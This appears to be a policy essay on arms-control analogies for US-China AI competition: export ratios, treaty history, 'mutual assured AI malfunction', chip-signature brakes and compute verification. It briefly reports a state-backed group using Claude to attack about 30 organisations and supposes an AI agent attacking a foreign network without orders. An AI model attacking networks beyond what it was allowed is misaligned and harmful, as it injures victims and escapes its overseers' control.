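The United States has already written one unequal ratio into its export rules. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed licensed exports of certain chips to China, provided that total shipments of each product did not exceed 50 percent of those to customers in the United States. Washington set this ratio unilaterally and can change it without China's agreement.

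Weaker states have sometimes agreed to such ratios. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In return, the other two powers promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The case suggests that a weaker power may accept inferiority for a while if the limits also bind the stronger one, but that the agreement becomes fragile once the weaker power thinks it can do better outside it.

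China's public position is that other countries should not hold back its development at all. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI, and objects to using technological monopolies and unilateral pressure to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. These statements serve China's interests, since the chip controls hit it hardest. They also suggest that Beijing would see a treaty on top of the existing controls as a request to make its own inferiority legally binding.

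The weaker power's willingness to accept a joint limit may depend on how strong it expects to be relative to its rival in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China's government might prefer a joint limit soon if it believed this estimate, but it would have reason to wait if it expected cheap electricity and better engineering to close the gap. North Korea faced a similar choice in the 1990s as its army decayed, and it chose nuclear weapons over conventional limits.

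The type of limit matters as well. A ratio preserves the gap, but a ceiling on the size of training runs, or a minimum wait between generations of models, would let the weaker side catch up while the stronger one stood still. Such limits would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. An American negotiator could fairly object that they would give away a lead his country had invested in. In exchange, the United States would get a slower race, which matters because the country that is ahead is likely to meet the dangers of the most advanced models first.

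The talks of autumn 2026 were about much smaller measures. When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents and toward further cooperation. Amodei praised these steps. A hotline doesn't reduce either side's capabilities, so inequality is no obstacle to it. It could be valuable if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without orders, because the victim would need to know quickly whether a government was responsible. The two Koreas also began with hotlines and notices, but these did not lead to limits on forces.

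In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, a question Møller's formula would also raise. He agrees that America cannot just stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves. But he argues that Amodei has asserted more than shown that a Chinese lead in AI would mean domination, since factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

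Middle powers have a different complaint, their dependence on the great powers and the giant cloud companies. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the cloud companies). A limit negotiated by the United States and China would not reduce that dependence. It might make the dependence permanent if the two countries used a treaty to stop anyone else from building advanced models.

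### Guarantors and saboteurs

Small states in the Gulf and the Baltic relied on the United States to protect them from a stronger neighbor. No third state could play this role between the United States and China, because none is strong enough to punish either one for breaking an agreement. The United States can help protect its allies by giving them its best AI models to defend their networks. Those allies would then be in a similar position to the Gulf monarchies, which got real protection along with foreign equipment they could not maintain alone.

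Middle powers have some leverage over the supply of chips. One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American AI data centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. In theory, their governments could threaten to withhold chips or machines from whichever power broke an agreement. But Taiwan depends on American arms and the Netherlands on NATO, so a threat against Washington would be hard to believe. Amadori and colleagues' *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a broader coalition, whose members would restrict dangerous research at home, check on each other and put increasing pressure on the superpowers to join.

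Buterin's emergency brake would not need a guarantor state. Large AI chips would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so the bodies could not shut down China's data centers and spare America's. This equal rule would take more from the stronger side, as it should under NOD. The United States would therefore have the least reason to agree, and someone would still have to make sure that no factory produced chips that could run without the signatures.

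Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that each power protect itself by threatening sabotage. They call the resulting balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers. A state that saw its rival close to an AI that would give it dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt the training, openly attack the data center's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the data center. Knowing this, neither state would try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build data centers far from cities to keep the balance stable.

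This proposal deals with unequal power better than Møller's formula does. China could deter the United States with less compute, as long as it could wreck some of the American compute. But the proposal is nearly the opposite of non-offensive defense, because each power has to keep the means to strike deep inside the other's territory. Better defenses for data centers would weaken the deterrent, and the rival might feel pressure to attack before they were ready. South Korea's plans to destroy North Korean missiles before launch create the same pressure to attack early.

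Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether sabotage could reliably stop an AI project, and whether a government would risk war with a nuclear power over one. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival might miss a breakthrough from better algorithms, or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a precise red line. It has sometimes worked that way between nuclear powers, but they could recognize a nuclear attack when it came. With AI, the two sides may not agree that anything dangerous is under way until one of them acts.

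### Counting chips and watching laboratories

Large data centers are about as easy to spot as tank divisions. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents, without the Chinese government's cooperation, to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing. Negotiators of a treaty on the number and size of such sites would start with better information than the two Koreas had about each other's bases.

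The chips themselves are harder to track. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The group inferred part of the smuggling from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of matching exports. An agreement that depended on knowing China's total compute would have to tolerate a large margin of error.

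With AI, as with armies, small violations matter most when the stronger side commits them. If the United States secretly kept 5 percent of its compute outside an agreement, the hidden part would equal more than a third of China's total, while 5 percent of China's compute would be less than a hundredth of America's. China therefore has good reason to want close inspection of American companies, but most American discussion is about how to detect Chinese violations.

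Inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for. Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each AI company with nearly the same access as its employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun doing it. The evaluators could notice if a company was using a new model to build the next one before the waiting period had ended, which no satellite could detect.

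Placing American and Chinese evaluators in each other's laboratories would be much harder, because they could also learn how to build better models there. The two Koreas' talks on inspections failed over a similar problem in 1992. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments only as far as they can, and to take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously. Neutral inspectors, or devices that report only how a chip is being used, might give away less, but neither would reveal much about algorithms, which a few researchers can improve without a large data center.

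### Where the comparison breaks down

Non-offensive defense depended on home ground, but an AI model works equally well against a computer in any country. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. The attackers did not need a Chinese model or a Chinese data center. Dependence on foreign supplies is the closest substitute for terrain as a limit on attack. In a missing-link design, a country leaves out of its own forces a component they would need for a long campaign. A country that runs its models on American chips also lacks such a component, but a rival chose which one and can withhold it from the country's defense as well.

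Copying has no close military parallel either. Kuwait's purchase of American tanks, for example, did not improve Iraq's. China's wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), because its developers can draw on the abilities of American models. Each advance by the leader therefore also strengthens its rival a few months later. The leader may give up less by slowing down than it appears, since Chinese companies that learn from American models would then have less to learn from. How much less it would give up depends on how far Chinese engineers could get on their own, and Z.AI's missed release date is one early piece of evidence about that.

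Armies also change slowly, so a neighbor usually has years to respond when a state begins to acquire major new weapons. AI compute grows much faster. Negotiators took 20 months to agree on the limits in the CFE Treaty. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, which would be about sevenfold over 20 months. A limit on the number of chips could therefore be out of date before anyone signed it. Waiting periods would stay useful longer because they restrict the pace of growth rather than the total amount.

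Finally, companies own most of the chips, whereas states owned the tanks in southern Africa and Korea. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The American government can block exports, but it does not decide when Anthropic trains a model. The November delay was one company's decision, which it can reverse. OpenAI also wants to slow the pace, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but neither company can make a promise to China for the other.

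Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to the companies at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rival could suspect Anthropic of protecting its lead, as the small states of southern Africa could have suspected Pretoria. Amodei now wants Congress to pass laws that would bind every American developer and let the government block dangerous training. Lifland supports that power, though he expects bitter disputes over how officials would use it. Without that power, an American president could sign an agreement with China on the pace of AI and have no sure way to carry it out.
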